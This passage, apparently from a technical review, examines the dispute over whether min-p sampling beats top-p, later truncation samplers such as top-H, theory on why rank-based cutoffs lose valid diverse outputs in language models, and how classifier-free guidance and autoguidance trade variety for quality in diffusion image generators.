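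The reanalysis refutes the claim of consistent superiority, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equally good. Five of the twelve tests favoured min-p at the 5% level, compared with an expected 0.6 if it had no advantage, and its average was higher in all twelve comparisons. However, the tests are not independent because they reuse the same participants and the same few stories. A small advantage for min-p is plausible on these data, but it is also plausible that these stories happened to favour it.

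The reviewed paper had also claimed that 54,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used min-p. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised this adoption. The number came from a text search that returned many false matches, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew it.

### The reply and a second human study

Nguyen and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They explain that the software in their first human study applied the temperature after the cutoff, which hides most of the difference between cutoffs. In the rainbow sentence, for example, top-p at 0.9 keeps only "light" when applied first, and no temperature can then bring back "water". They also argue that participants overlooked broken text, citing a garbled story at $T=3$ that received 7 or 8 out of 10.

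The order of the two steps can't explain the scores for plain sampling, which has no cutoff. Its stories at $T=2$ scored 7.85 for quality in the first study but 1.03 and 1.30 in the second. A hidden cutoff might explain the difference, because the Hugging Face library, which produced the first set of stories, keeps only the fifty most likely tokens by default.

In the second study, the researchers applied the temperature first, told participants to penalise incoherence, and showed one complete story for each setting. Min-p did far better at high temperatures. At $T=3$, its stricter setting of 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality, against 1.23 for top-p at 0.9. At $T=2$, those two settings scored about the same (7.50 and 7.37), but with looser cutoffs, min-p scored 6.03 and top-p scored 1.37.

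Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p sometimes helps at high temperatures, but they see no reason to use high temperatures, because scores are better at lower temperatures. Across all settings, the best quality score was 7.57 for min-p, 7.43 for plain sampling and 7.37 for top-p. These differences are smaller than the standard errors of the scores.

A high temperature could still be worthwhile if it increased diversity. The revised paper reports a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and $T=2$, the highest in the study, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the raw data. By their figure, this setting scores lower on both quality and diversity than min-p at 0.1 and the same temperature. Neither diversity figure is a good measure of diversity between outputs, because participants saw only one story for each setting.

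Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing samplers at the same temperature, arguing that users commonly choose a temperature and keep it. They cite independent tests that reproduced min-p's lead at medium and high temperatures. Someone who has already settled on $T=1.5$ has a good reason to prefer min-p to top-p at 0.9, since Llama 3.1 8B solves 67% of the maths problems with min-p and 48% with top-p. This supports min-p as a safeguard against a badly chosen temperature, which is a weaker claim than that it improves the best attainable combination of quality and diversity.

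### Giving every sampler the same amount of tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger test on GSM8K. They tested nine models, each in a base and a post-trained version, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They compared plain sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p, with six cutoff values for each of the last three. The experiments took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics chips.

To give each sampler the same amount of tuning, the critics picked $N$ settings at random for each one and recorded the best score. They repeated this 150 times for each $N$ from 1 to 100 and averaged the results. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was better for the other three. The min-p authors objected that the prompt format was suitable only for Llama models, although the critics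 had copied it from the min-p authors' own notebook. In a rerun with the standard format, min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models and the other results barely changed.

This is strong evidence that min-p does not raise the best accuracy a user can reach. But the sweep did not measure diversity, so it can't show whether min-p gives better accuracy at the same diversity. The old tests of GANs also did not measure diversity. Many of the models in the sweep scored highest at low temperatures, where all samplers behave similarly, and at temperature zero the samplers are identical.

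Nguyen and colleagues measured both accuracy and diversity in one experiment. They ran Mistral 7B with twenty settings each of min-p and top-p, and plotted accuracy on GSM8K against the variety of the correct solutions. Min-p came closer to the best trade-off between the two. However, top-p's results clustered together, so the experiment may have explored less of top-p's range of trade-offs than of min-p's. It also covered only one model and one set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues did not repeat it, and it remains the most relevant evidence in min-p's favour.

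Comparing two samplers at the same temperature is a poor test because one sampler's usual cutoff may be stricter than the other's. Results in different parts of the appendix to *Turning Up the Heat* show how much this matters for Mistral 7B on GSM8K.

| Setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| $T=2$, top-p at 0.9 | 0.0% |
| $T=2$, min-p at its usual setting | 6.2% |
| $T=2$, top-p at 0.5 with top-k at 10 | 30.4% |
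| $T=2$, min-p at 0.3 | 30.8% |
| $T=2$, min-p at 0.7 | 40.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.4% |

Tightening either cutoff raises accuracy far more than switching from top-p to min-p at their usual values. Min-p at 0.7 keeps only tokens at least 70% as probable as the most likely token, so it is close to greedy decoding and removes most of the variety that a high temperature is meant to provide. A fair test therefore has to vary each sampler's temperature and cutoff together, measure quality and diversity for every combination, and compare the best trade-offs each sampler achieves. If only quality matters, the test should compare the samplers at their best settings, whatever the temperature.

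A sampler can appear better than another by chance if researchers try more settings for it. In the model-judged writing test, each win rate had a standard error of about 1.9 points. If every setting truly won 50% of the time and the errors were independent, the best of twenty settings would appear to win 53.5% on average, and the best of two only 51.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues count more than twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p in that test, and more than ten times as many as for plain sampling. Researchers can guard against this bias by trying equal numbers of settings and by retesting each sampler's best setting on new prompts.

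The reanalysis began with a failed attempt to improve on min-p. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) recounts that a colleague spent three months on the attempt before finding that he could make almost any sampler look best if he didn't tune them all equally. Conferences have rejected the critique more than once, and during review at ICML 2026 it was referred for an ethics review because it might insinuate misconduct.

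### Top-H and other successors

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, object that min-p looks only at the top token. Two distributions can have the same top probability and very different tails, and min-p applies the same threshold to both. Their rule, top-H, limits entropy instead. It adds tokens from the most probable downwards for as long as

$$H(q) \le \alpha H(p)$$

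where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's full distribution, $H(q)$ is the entropy of the kept tokens after rescaling, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. In the example with 500 small tokens, the full entropy is 3.80 and the limit is 1.52, so top-H keeps 131 tokens. That puts it between min-p with one and top-p with 401.

The paper's summary reports that top-H improves on min-p by "up to 25.63%" on creative writing benchmarks. The figure is a difference in percentage points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. At $T=2$, Llama 3.1 8B solved 39.35% of them with top-H and 13.72% with min-p. With top-H at $T=1$ it solved 76.35%, so the reported gain comes from a temperature that is a poor choice for getting correct answers.

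The min-p baseline is also suspiciously weak. Its accuracy rose from 48.9% at $T=1$ to 58.0% at $T=1.5$, although extra randomness should have lowered it. Nguyen and colleagues had reported about 80% and 67% for the same model at those temperatures, with a looser min-p cutoff. Differences in software or in how the test extracts answers might explain the gap, but either would make the 25-point gain hard to interpret.

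The tuning was also unequal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from seventeen values, using fifty prompts from one of their test sets and the same judge instructions they later used to score stories. They took the best of three settings for top-k, but left min-p at 0.1 and top-p at 0.9.

The results are more mixed when each sampler is judged by its best score across the three temperatures tested. On GSM8K, top-H beats the better of top-p and min-p by between 1.3 and 8.4 points on all three models. On GPQA, it loses to top-p on Llama (30.6% against 32.8%) and to min-p on Qwen2.5 3B (28.8% against 30.1%). These comparisons included no temperature below 1, where Llama had done best on GSM8K in the earlier tests. The strongest evidence for top-H is its story scores. Averaged over three prompts on Llama, it scored 8.4 out of 10 at its best temperature, against 7.6 for top-p and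 7.4 for min-p. These comparisons aren't a fair test, but the story result is large enough to justify one in which all the samplers are tuned equally.

Schaeffer makes similar criticisms of p-less sampling, a cutoff with no setting to tune, which ICLR chose for an oral presentation in 2026. The main measure used to evaluate p-less combines accuracy at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, so much of its advantage comes from high temperatures, where the accuracy of other methods drops sharply. When its developers tried more settings on one model, top-p at 0.4 scored 0.264 on this measure and p-less scored 0.267. P-less is still convenient because it needs no tuning, even if it only matches a well-tuned alternative.

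*Min-k Sampling* proposes another cutoff, placed at a sharp drop in the sorted token scores. It proves that temperature has no effect on which tokens this cutoff keeps, and reports good text at temperatures where other cutoffs fail. Temperature also has no effect on any existing cutoff that is applied before it, so the obvious baseline for comparison is top-p applied before temperature.

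## Random digits and US states: why valid answers stay out of reach

Top-k, top-p, min-p and their successors differ only in where they cut off the ranking of tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked how much variety any such rule must lose, even with the best possible cutoff. They tested 14 language models and concluded that much of the loss comes from the models' own probabilities, so a better cutoff can recover only part of it.

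They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its default settings, to "Name a random city in the world". The vast majority of its answers were "Valparaíso, Chile". That answer is valid, but so are thousands of others that the model hardly ever gave. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the same pattern with numbers. Asked 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 78% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

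Banayeeanzade measures diversity as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number of valid outputs that exist. By this measure, GPT-4o's diversity here would be below 5% even if it had spread its other answers evenly over the remaining 99 numbers.

### Order and shape

A model is order-calibrated at some position in a text if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. If an invalid token is more probable than a valid one, any probability cutoff will drop valid tokens, admit invalid ones, or both.

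Shape calibration is a stricter requirement. Let $N(v)$ be the number of valid outputs that begin with the text so far followed by token $v$. The model is shape-calibrated if

$$p(v) \propto N(v)$$

When the task is to name a random US state, "New" should get four times the probability of "Texas", because four states begin with "New". An invalid token begins no valid output, so its probability should be zero, which means that perfect shape calibration implies perfect order.

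Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that, in real distributions, token scores fall roughly in a straight line over the top ranks and then flatten out. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, probabilities drop by a roughly constant factor from one top token to the next. They then decline slowly through a long tail. Raising the temperature moves probability into this tail, where invalid tokens outnumber valid ones.

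If the model ranks every valid answer above every invalid one but spreads probability badly among them, a well-placed cutoff can remove the invalid answers, and a high temperature can then even out the probabilities of the rest. If some invalid answers rank above valid ones, the sampler needs information besides the ranking to separate them.

### Forcing unlikely words into a story

Nobody can list all the valid ways to continue a story, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues estimated which tokens were valid. They took prompts for stories, jokes, poems and similar tasks from NoveltyBench, an existing test of variety. At a chosen position, they forced the model to use a particular token and let it finish the text by greedy decoding. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, then scored the finished text from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. The threshold for validity was 9. They tried every tenth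 token among the top thousand at three positions in a row, for a total of a million branches.

After a story's first token, "In", the token at index 507 in the model's ranking was "ebriated". It led to a sentence about an old streetlamp "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which the judge gave 10. The token at index 208 led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which got 7. Any cutoff that allows "ebriated" therefore also allows the typing error. Some good openings ranked far lower, such as "Darth", which was at about 35,000 and also began a story that scored 10.

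To measure how much variety such tokens would add, the researchers built an oracle, a filter that used the validity labels to allow only valid tokens at the first two steps. The model then continued as usual. For the ordinary samplers, they tried twelve temperatures with several cutoffs and reported the most diverse setting that kept validity at 80% or more. The table shows embedding diversity, which is the average distance in meaning between pairs of outputs, and Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording (lower means more varied).

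| Filter | Distance in meaning | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Choosing two words differently changes the average distance in meaning between stories, which is notable because two words are a small part of a story. The oracle's lead over top-k is modest for meaning, though, and almost disappears for wording. The values for meaning have spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, about twice the oracle's lead on that measure. Top-k's cutoff was chosen from six values and min-p's from four, so their order in the table adds little evidence to the dispute over min-p's gains.

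The oracle's lead also probably reflects both failures. According to the paper's appendix, the oracle collected a thousand valid tokens and drew from them uniformly, whereas an ordinary sampler keeps the model's uneven probabilities. Some of the added variety may therefore come from the uniform draw rather than from better sorting.

The judge makes errors too. In a check of 100 texts, it agreed with human labels on 81%, and the three human labellers agreed only reasonably well among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76). Suppose a model ranked 500 valid tokens above 500 invalid ones, and a judge mislabelled 19% of them at random. A cutoff at 500 would then seem to keep 19% invalid tokens and miss 19% of the valid ones, even though the ranking was perfect. Errors like these probably account for some of the measured disorder. The greedy completions seem to matter less, since sampling ten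 completions per token gave almost the same curves.

### Words that people chose

Human text can show whether a cutoff excludes valid words without anyone having to judge validity, because any word a person wrote was a possible continuation, whatever probability a model gives it. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and counted how many of the writers' tokens each cutoff would have excluded. Top-k at 10 excluded 18%, and both top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.9 excluded about 8%. The writers' typical token ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a minority ranked very low.

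Small losses per token add up over a sentence. If 8% of a writer's tokens cannot be sampled and the exclusions are independent, only 19% of twenty-token sentences can be reproduced in full. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions may depend on one another, which would change the figure.

The case against the ranking is that valid tokens lie beyond the cutoff and that invalid tokens rank above them, but this evidence supports only the first claim. Top-p at 0.9 kept 92% of the model's probability on average and excluded 8.8% of human tokens, so writers used the discarded tail about as often as the model predicted. A model with a perfect ranking would lose a similar share, because there are more valid tokens than the cutoff allows.

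The kind of cutoff matters. Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed floor. With a floor of 0.0003, it excluded 4.2% of human-written tokens, half as many as top-p at 0.9, while keeping about the same number of candidates on average (91, compared with 86 for top-p).

*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) gives the ranking problem less weight. It leaves invalid tokens above the cutoff out of its evaluation because no truncation rule can remove them. It also treats them as less harmful than a badly chosen cutoff, since most unsuitable tokens are in the tail. Finding out which problem matters more requires tasks for which every valid answer is known.

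### Fifty states and ten digits

Researchers had already tested models on random choices from a short list. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) compared a model's imaginary rolls of a twenty-sided die with a uniform distribution. *SimpleStrat* (2024) made the same comparison for questions with several correct answers, such as "Name one Great Lake in the United States."

Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked the model to name a random US state in one task and to give a sequence of two to four random digits, separated by commas, in the other. Because every valid output is known, they could run each one through the model, multiply its token probabilities, and calculate validity and diversity exactly. They varied temperature and cutoff together, which a fair comparison of samplers requires.

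A second test used a weaker oracle, which is given the number of valid tokens at each step but not which ones they are. If ten are valid, it keeps the top ten. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the state task, this oracle reached full validity and full diversity, which none of the standard cutoffs did. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the standard cutoffs failed only because they didn't fall where the valid tokens ended.

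A fixed top-k cutoff has trouble here because the number of valid continuations changes at each step. Counting each word as one token, the fifty states have 45 different first words. After "New" there are four valid continuations, and after "Texas" there is only one, which is to stop. Setting k to 45 would keep every state but also keep 44 wrong continuations after "Texas", while setting k to 1 would produce the same state every time.

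Once the invalid tokens are removed, raising the temperature can't produce invalid answers, and this is how the oracle gets its diversity. If each of the 45 first words were equally likely, diversity would be about 96% by Banayeeanzade's measure, even though New York would get only a quarter of Texas's share because four states begin with "New".

On random digits, the same oracle with the same model did not reach high diversity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues take this as a sign that the order is wrong as well as the shape. Their results for four model families support this less clearly, because the oracle often came close to full validity and diversity on plain digits. It fell short more consistently when the prompt also limited the sum of the digits.

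A limit on the sum makes ranking harder because the correct probability of the first digit depends on how many second digits can follow it. If two digits may add up to at most 3, there are ten valid pairs, of which four start with 0, three with 1, two with 2 and one with 3. The first digit should therefore be 0 in 40% of cases and 3 in 10%. If the model is biased toward 7, it may rank 7 above 3, and an oracle that keeps the top four digits will then keep 7 even though no valid pair starts with it.

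The paper's main text requires the digits in this version of the task to add up exactly to a target, but the printed prompt asks for a sum of "at most" the target. If the researchers scored answers by the exact rule, they would have marked some answers that followed the prompt as invalid, and the model's ranking would look worse than it is.

### Exact probabilities for a random number

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), an independent study, measured the shape problem without sampling error by calculating the probability that small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, give to each integer when asked for a random one. Each calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number, since otherwise the probability of "1" would also include answers that begin with "1", such as "17".

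Ansari reports $\ln N - H$, the gap between each distribution's entropy $H$ and the maximum possible entropy. Banayeeanzade's diversity equals $e^{-(\ln N - H)}$, so the two studies are directly comparable. For numbers from 1 to 30, the chat version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 0.9996 when its reply had to begin with "Answer:". Its diversity was 3.3%, the lowest possible with thirty valid answers. OLMo-2-7B, a base model, had a validity of 99.5% and a diversity of 97%.

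The OLMo result shows that a language model can give valid and diverse answers at temperature 1 without a cutoff, at least when it makes a single choice from thirty options. In all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared, the post-trained model chose less uniformly, so post-training is one possible cause of the badly shaped distribution.

Ansari also checked whether the sampler caused the uneven output. Total variation distance measures how much probability would have to move to make a distribution uniform. At temperature 1, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 increased this distance by a median of 0.035, but the median for the chat models was already 0.74. The missing numbers followed a pattern, with the chat models almost never choosing 1 or the top of the range and rarely choosing multiples of 10.

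Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct such extreme preferences. In one test, Jang and colleagues stated the proportions to sample from in the prompt and measured a gap of 14 between the top two token scores. Getting a 70–30 split from that gap would require a temperature of $14/\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 16.5$, but OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2. The model evidently interpreted the request correctly, because it could give the proportions almost perfectly when asked to describe them.

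*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better result, with near-perfect uniformity for most models asked for a random four-digit PIN. This task is close to the longest digit task above, where Banayeeanzade's smaller models did worst. However, it takes a very large sample to distinguish an even choice among all 10,000 PINs from a choice among only a few thousand of them. Results also varied with the language of the prompt. When asked for an integer from −10 to 10, Kimi-k2.5 chose fairly evenly in English but collapsed completely in Chinese.

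### Why the losses multiply

A model that makes one random choice badly will usually do much worse over ten, because each step loses some validity and some diversity. Suppose the most likely token at each step has probability 0.9, the next 0.09, the next 0.009 and so on, and only the top two are valid. Each step is then valid 99% of the time, so all ten steps are valid about 90% of the time.

Diversity falls much faster. Among valid choices, the model takes the top token ten times out of eleven. The entropy of that choice is 0.305, which makes $e^{0.305} \approx 1.36$ effective options out of 2, or 68%. Over ten steps, this leaves $0.68^{10} \approx 2\%$. Changing the temperature gives these results:

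| Temperature | Validity of ten steps | Diversity | Effective number of valid outputs (out of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 24% | 248 |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved a general version. They assume that all valid outputs have the same length, that the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position, that probabilities fall by a constant factor at each position, and that the valid tokens are always on top. Let $m$ be the number of positions with at least two valid choices. Whatever the temperature, if validity is at least $1-\epsilon$, then the diversity $\mathrm{Div}(p)$ satisfies

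$$\mathrm{Div}(p) \le e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where $c(\epsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

The proof follows the example. If each token is $q$ times as probable as the one ranked above it and the $v$ most probable tokens are valid, the chance of an invalid token is $q^v$. The probability that the whole output is valid is the product of the probabilities of a valid token at each step, so no step can have an error rate above $\epsilon$, and $q$ can be at most $\epsilon^{1/v}$. A small $q$ makes the choice among valid tokens uneven, which lowers entropy by at least $c(\epsilon)$ at each of the $m$ positions. Entropies add across steps, and diversity is an exponential of entropy, so the losses in diversity multiply.

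For the ten-step example, the theorem guarantees only that diversity is below 23%, whereas the true value is 2%. The bound is loose because the proof lets each step use up the whole error allowance, which ten steps can't all do. As the validity requirement gets stricter, the bound falls towards $2^{-m}$, which for the example is one effective output out of 1,024.

The theorem applies to temperature used alone. In the example, top-k sampling with k = 2 would avoid the tradeoff, as the count-only oracle did for the states. A geometric decline is an idealisation. Real models have heavier tails, so a high temperature without a cutoff would produce even more invalid answers.

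Another theorem covers cutoffs when the model ranks tokens in the wrong order. It assumes the sampler draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Precision at a step is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid outputs that remain reachable. Overall precision and recall are the products of their values at each step. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a step hard if every cutoff that keeps the loss of precision below some limit lowers recall by at least a certain amount.

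Suppose an output has 50 hard steps, and at each one, precision of 99% or more costs at least 10% of recall. For the whole output to have a precision of 90%, at most ten steps can fall below 99%, because $0.99^{11}$ is already less than 0.9. The other forty must each give up 10% of recall, so no more than $0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$ of valid outputs remain reachable. In general, with $m$ hard steps and an overall precision of at least $1-\delta$,

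$$\text{recall} \le \exp\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)_{+}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the precision limit and $\rho$ the minimum recall cost, both as logarithms, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero.

The definition is too strong because it requires a step to be hard under every decoding rule. A rule that kept exactly the valid tokens would lose neither precision nor recall, so no step could be hard. The theorem makes sense if it is limited to rules that keep tokens by rank. The theorem also doesn't establish how many steps in real text are hard. The experiments covered three consecutive positions in open-ended text and sequences of up to four digits, so any claim about losses over a whole page is an extrapolation.

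### Larger models and signals other than rank

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that order calibration improved only slightly with model size in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. This suggests that a lack of capability isn't the main cause of these failures. If it were, bigger models should have fewer of them.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. An equal chance for every valid answer is the right target for a random state, but not for the first word of a story. Cao and colleagues instead use human writing as the standard. They compare the entropy of a model's own text with its log loss on human text, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to what people wrote. The two are equal for a well-calibrated model.

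In base models, the entropy was higher than the log loss and rose as the text grew longer, a sign that errors were accumulating. Larger models had almost the same problem. In newer model families, the error on ordinary text shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so cutting it to a tenth would take a model about 50 million times larger. For code, the exponent was about −0.35, so the same cut would take a model about 700 times larger.

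Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rare tokens. A model that has seen a token only once handles it badly, and one such token can disrupt the text that follows. Ordinary text has a heavier tail of rare tokens than code, so more training data keeps adding new ones.

They also proved that a model can reduce its excess entropy without raising its log loss, the measure they use for diversity. Their method changes the probability of each candidate token $y_t$ according to how uncertain the text would be after it:

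$$p'(y_t) \propto \exp\left\{(1+\alpha_t)\ln p(y_t) - \alpha_t H_{\text{future}}(y_t)\right\}$$

When $\alpha_t$ is positive, a token likely to derail the text loses probability, and an unusual token with a stable continuation can overtake it. This change in ranking lets the method avoid the limit on rank-based cutoffs. The proof assumes that one can train models to predict this future entropy accurately. The method would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, and Cao and colleagues consider it impractical.

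Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise recommend that samplers use evidence of validity other than a token's rank. In one example, they sorted a model's solutions to a coding problem by probability and found correct and incorrect programs mixed throughout the list. Running the programs would have separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones, but no probability threshold could have.

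## Image generators: guidance strength, and the common source of new and malformed images

Most image generators are diffusion models. They don't pick from a ranked list of tokens, so top-k and similar methods have no direct counterpart in them. Users instead trade variety for quality with a setting called guidance strength. For small diffusion models, there is also a theory that uses the training images to predict individual outputs, including those with too many arms or legs.

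### From noise to an image

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and teaching a neural network, the denoiser, to guess the clean image from the noisy one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards the denoiser's guess. If $x$ is the current image and $D(x)$ is the guess, a step from noise level $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ gives

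$$x' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x + \left(1 - \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)D(x)$$

In this version, the starting noise is the only random ingredient.

BigGAN, an older kind of image generator, had a setting much like temperature. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) introduced the model, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. Its "truncation trick" redraws any number whose size exceeds a threshold, which makes individual images better but the whole set less varied. Because the networks were not trained on truncated inputs, the trick worked on only 16% of them, or 60% when training included an extra penalty.

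The obvious equivalents of low-temperature sampling fail in diffusion models. Ho and Salimans (2022) report in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that reducing the noise some samplers add at each step, for example, produces blurry images. The method they proposed instead, classifier-free guidance, became standard.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans train one network to denoise images both with and without a label, by blanking out the label in a fraction of the training examples. During generation, the program runs the network both ways at every step and extrapolates from one guess past the other:

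$$D_w(x) = D_0(x) + w\,[D_1(x) - D_0(x)]$$

Here $D_1$ is the guess with the label (or text prompt) and $D_0$ is the guess without it. A weight of $w=1$ means no guidance. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their 0.3 is 1.3 here.)

Guidance with weight $w$ roughly multiplies the chance of each image $x$ by $p(c|x)^{w-1}$, where $p(c|x)$ is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to class $c$. Suppose a third of all malamute pictures are clear portraits with $p(c|x)=0.9$, a third show the dog in a dark room (0.5), and a third show it far away (0.1). A weight of 3 multiplies these shares by 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, so 76% of the generated images are portraits and only 1% show a distant dog. The images become easier to recognise and more alike. The real sampler follows this formula only loosely and can drop even more variety, as Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guiding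 a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*.

Researchers measure the effect by using another network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists for real and generated images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images, which approximates validity. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated images, which approximates diversity. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the usual versions of both. FID (Fréchet Inception distance) compares the mean and covariance of the two sets of lists, and a lower score is better.

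Ho and Salimans reported these results for images 128 pixels wide, measured by FID and the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises confidently.

| Guidance weight | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The FID is almost the same at guidance weights of 1 (no guidance) and 2, but for opposite reasons. Without guidance the images are varied but many are poor, while at 2 they are cleaner but more uniform. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that a decent FID can come from high precision, high recall or something in between.

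Separate measurements of precision and recall show the tradeoff more directly. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance weight for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. Recall was highest with no guidance. Precision rose from 0.62 at a weight of 1.6 to 0.69 at 3.5, then fell to 0.61 at 11.5, so by this measure very strong guidance reduced quality as well as diversity.

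Changing when guidance applies can improve on the standard method's tradeoff between precision and recall. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) compared whole precision–recall curves on 10,240 images. Guidance that adjusts itself during generation covered about the same range of recall as the standard method, with better precision.

Guidance can improve average quality while making some images worse. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) simulated 10,000 images at each weight and found that guidance lowered the classifier's probability of the right class for some of them. Guidance does reduce the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is that probability. Two images with $p=0.5$ have an average $1/p$ of 2, whereas one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an average of 5.6. Images with very low $p$ dominate this average, so reducing it should make the worst failures rarer.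 That is closer to predictable quality than a higher mean $p$ would be, although $p$ measures only how recognisable the subject is to the classifier.

### Guiding a model with a worse version of itself

Karras and colleagues argue that classifier-free guidance both pushes images towards the label, which reduces variety, and removes badly formed images. Training heavily penalises a model for leaving out any training image, so the model spreads some probability over unusual images that it hasn't learnt to draw well. Generating images without a label is a harder task and gets less training, so the model's distribution for that task spreads even wider. Guidance moves images away from the prediction made without a label, which pulls them back towards the region the model has learnt well.

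Backour and colleagues found signs of both effects in a small model. Guidance made FID worse at high noise levels, where the difference between the two guesses consisted almost entirely of information about the label. It improved FID by 4–10% at low noise levels, where the difference was smaller than the model's error.

Autoguidance, the method that Karras and colleagues propose, keeps only the second effect. It uses the same formula, but $D_0$ is now a smaller, less-trained version of the main model with the same label. For a simplified picture, suppose real images of a class have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 along some scale, the main model has a spread of $s_1=1.2$ and the weak one $s_0=1.5$. If all three are normal distributions, combining the models as densities gives a spread $s_w$ with

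$$\frac{1}{s_w^2} = \frac{w}{s_1^2} - \frac{w-1}{s_0^2}$$

At $w=2$ the spread is 1.03, close to the true value, and at $w=3$ it is 0.91, too narrow. As long as both models have the right centre, the guided images do too. A weak model without a label, however, would cover all classes and have a different centre. If that centre were one unit to the left, $w=2$ would move the guided images 0.47 units to the right, away from the other classes but also away from the centre of the real images.

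The table gives FID on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | No guidance | Classifier-free | Classifier-free, some noise levels only | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| Largest, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Small, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | not given | 1.01 |
| Small, 512 pixels, no labels | 11.67 | not possible | not possible | 3.86 |

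With autoguidance, the small model beat the largest model using either form of classifier-free guidance. Training the guiding model added only 3.6% to the training computation. Autoguidance had an extra tunable setting that controlled how the guiding model's weights were averaged over training, but the small model still scored 1.53 when both models used the same value for it.

Karras and colleagues also tested why the method works. They damaged a good model by randomly disabling 5% of its internal signals, a technique called dropout. This raised FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding the damaged model with a copy that had 10% dropout brought FID back to 2.55. Guidance did not help when the two copies had different kinds of damage. For guidance to work, the weak model apparently has to make larger errors of the same kinds as the main model.

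These results don't fully support the paper's claim to control quality "without compromising the amount of variation". FID combines quality and variety, and Karras and colleagues left precision and recall to future work. A model that had lost much of its variety would struggle to reach an FID of 1.01, and the example images have more varied compositions than those made with classifier-free guidance, but neither fact shows that variety stays constant as the guidance weight rises.

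### Later findings on autoguidance

Backour and colleagues dispute that guidance corrects errors. A correction should move the denoiser's guess closer to its training target, the average clean image. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance at the published weight increased the denoising error at every step, by up to four times.

They propose that guidance restores variation missing from the blurry average. In their model, a network learns the average of only $m$ clean images that could lie behind a given noisy one. Its guess then misses the true average by a small random amount, with $1/m$ of the variance of those clean images. With $m_1$ images for the strong model, $m_0$ for the weak one and independent errors, guidance restores the full variance when

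$$\frac{w^2}{m_1} + \frac{(w-1)^2}{m_0} = 1$$

For $m_1=16$ and $m_0=4$, the solution is $w \approx 2.5$. At this weight, the guided guess resembles one sharp image instead of a blend of many. A practical version of this rule came close to the published guidance weights of eleven models. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gave 7.44, compared with the published 7.5.

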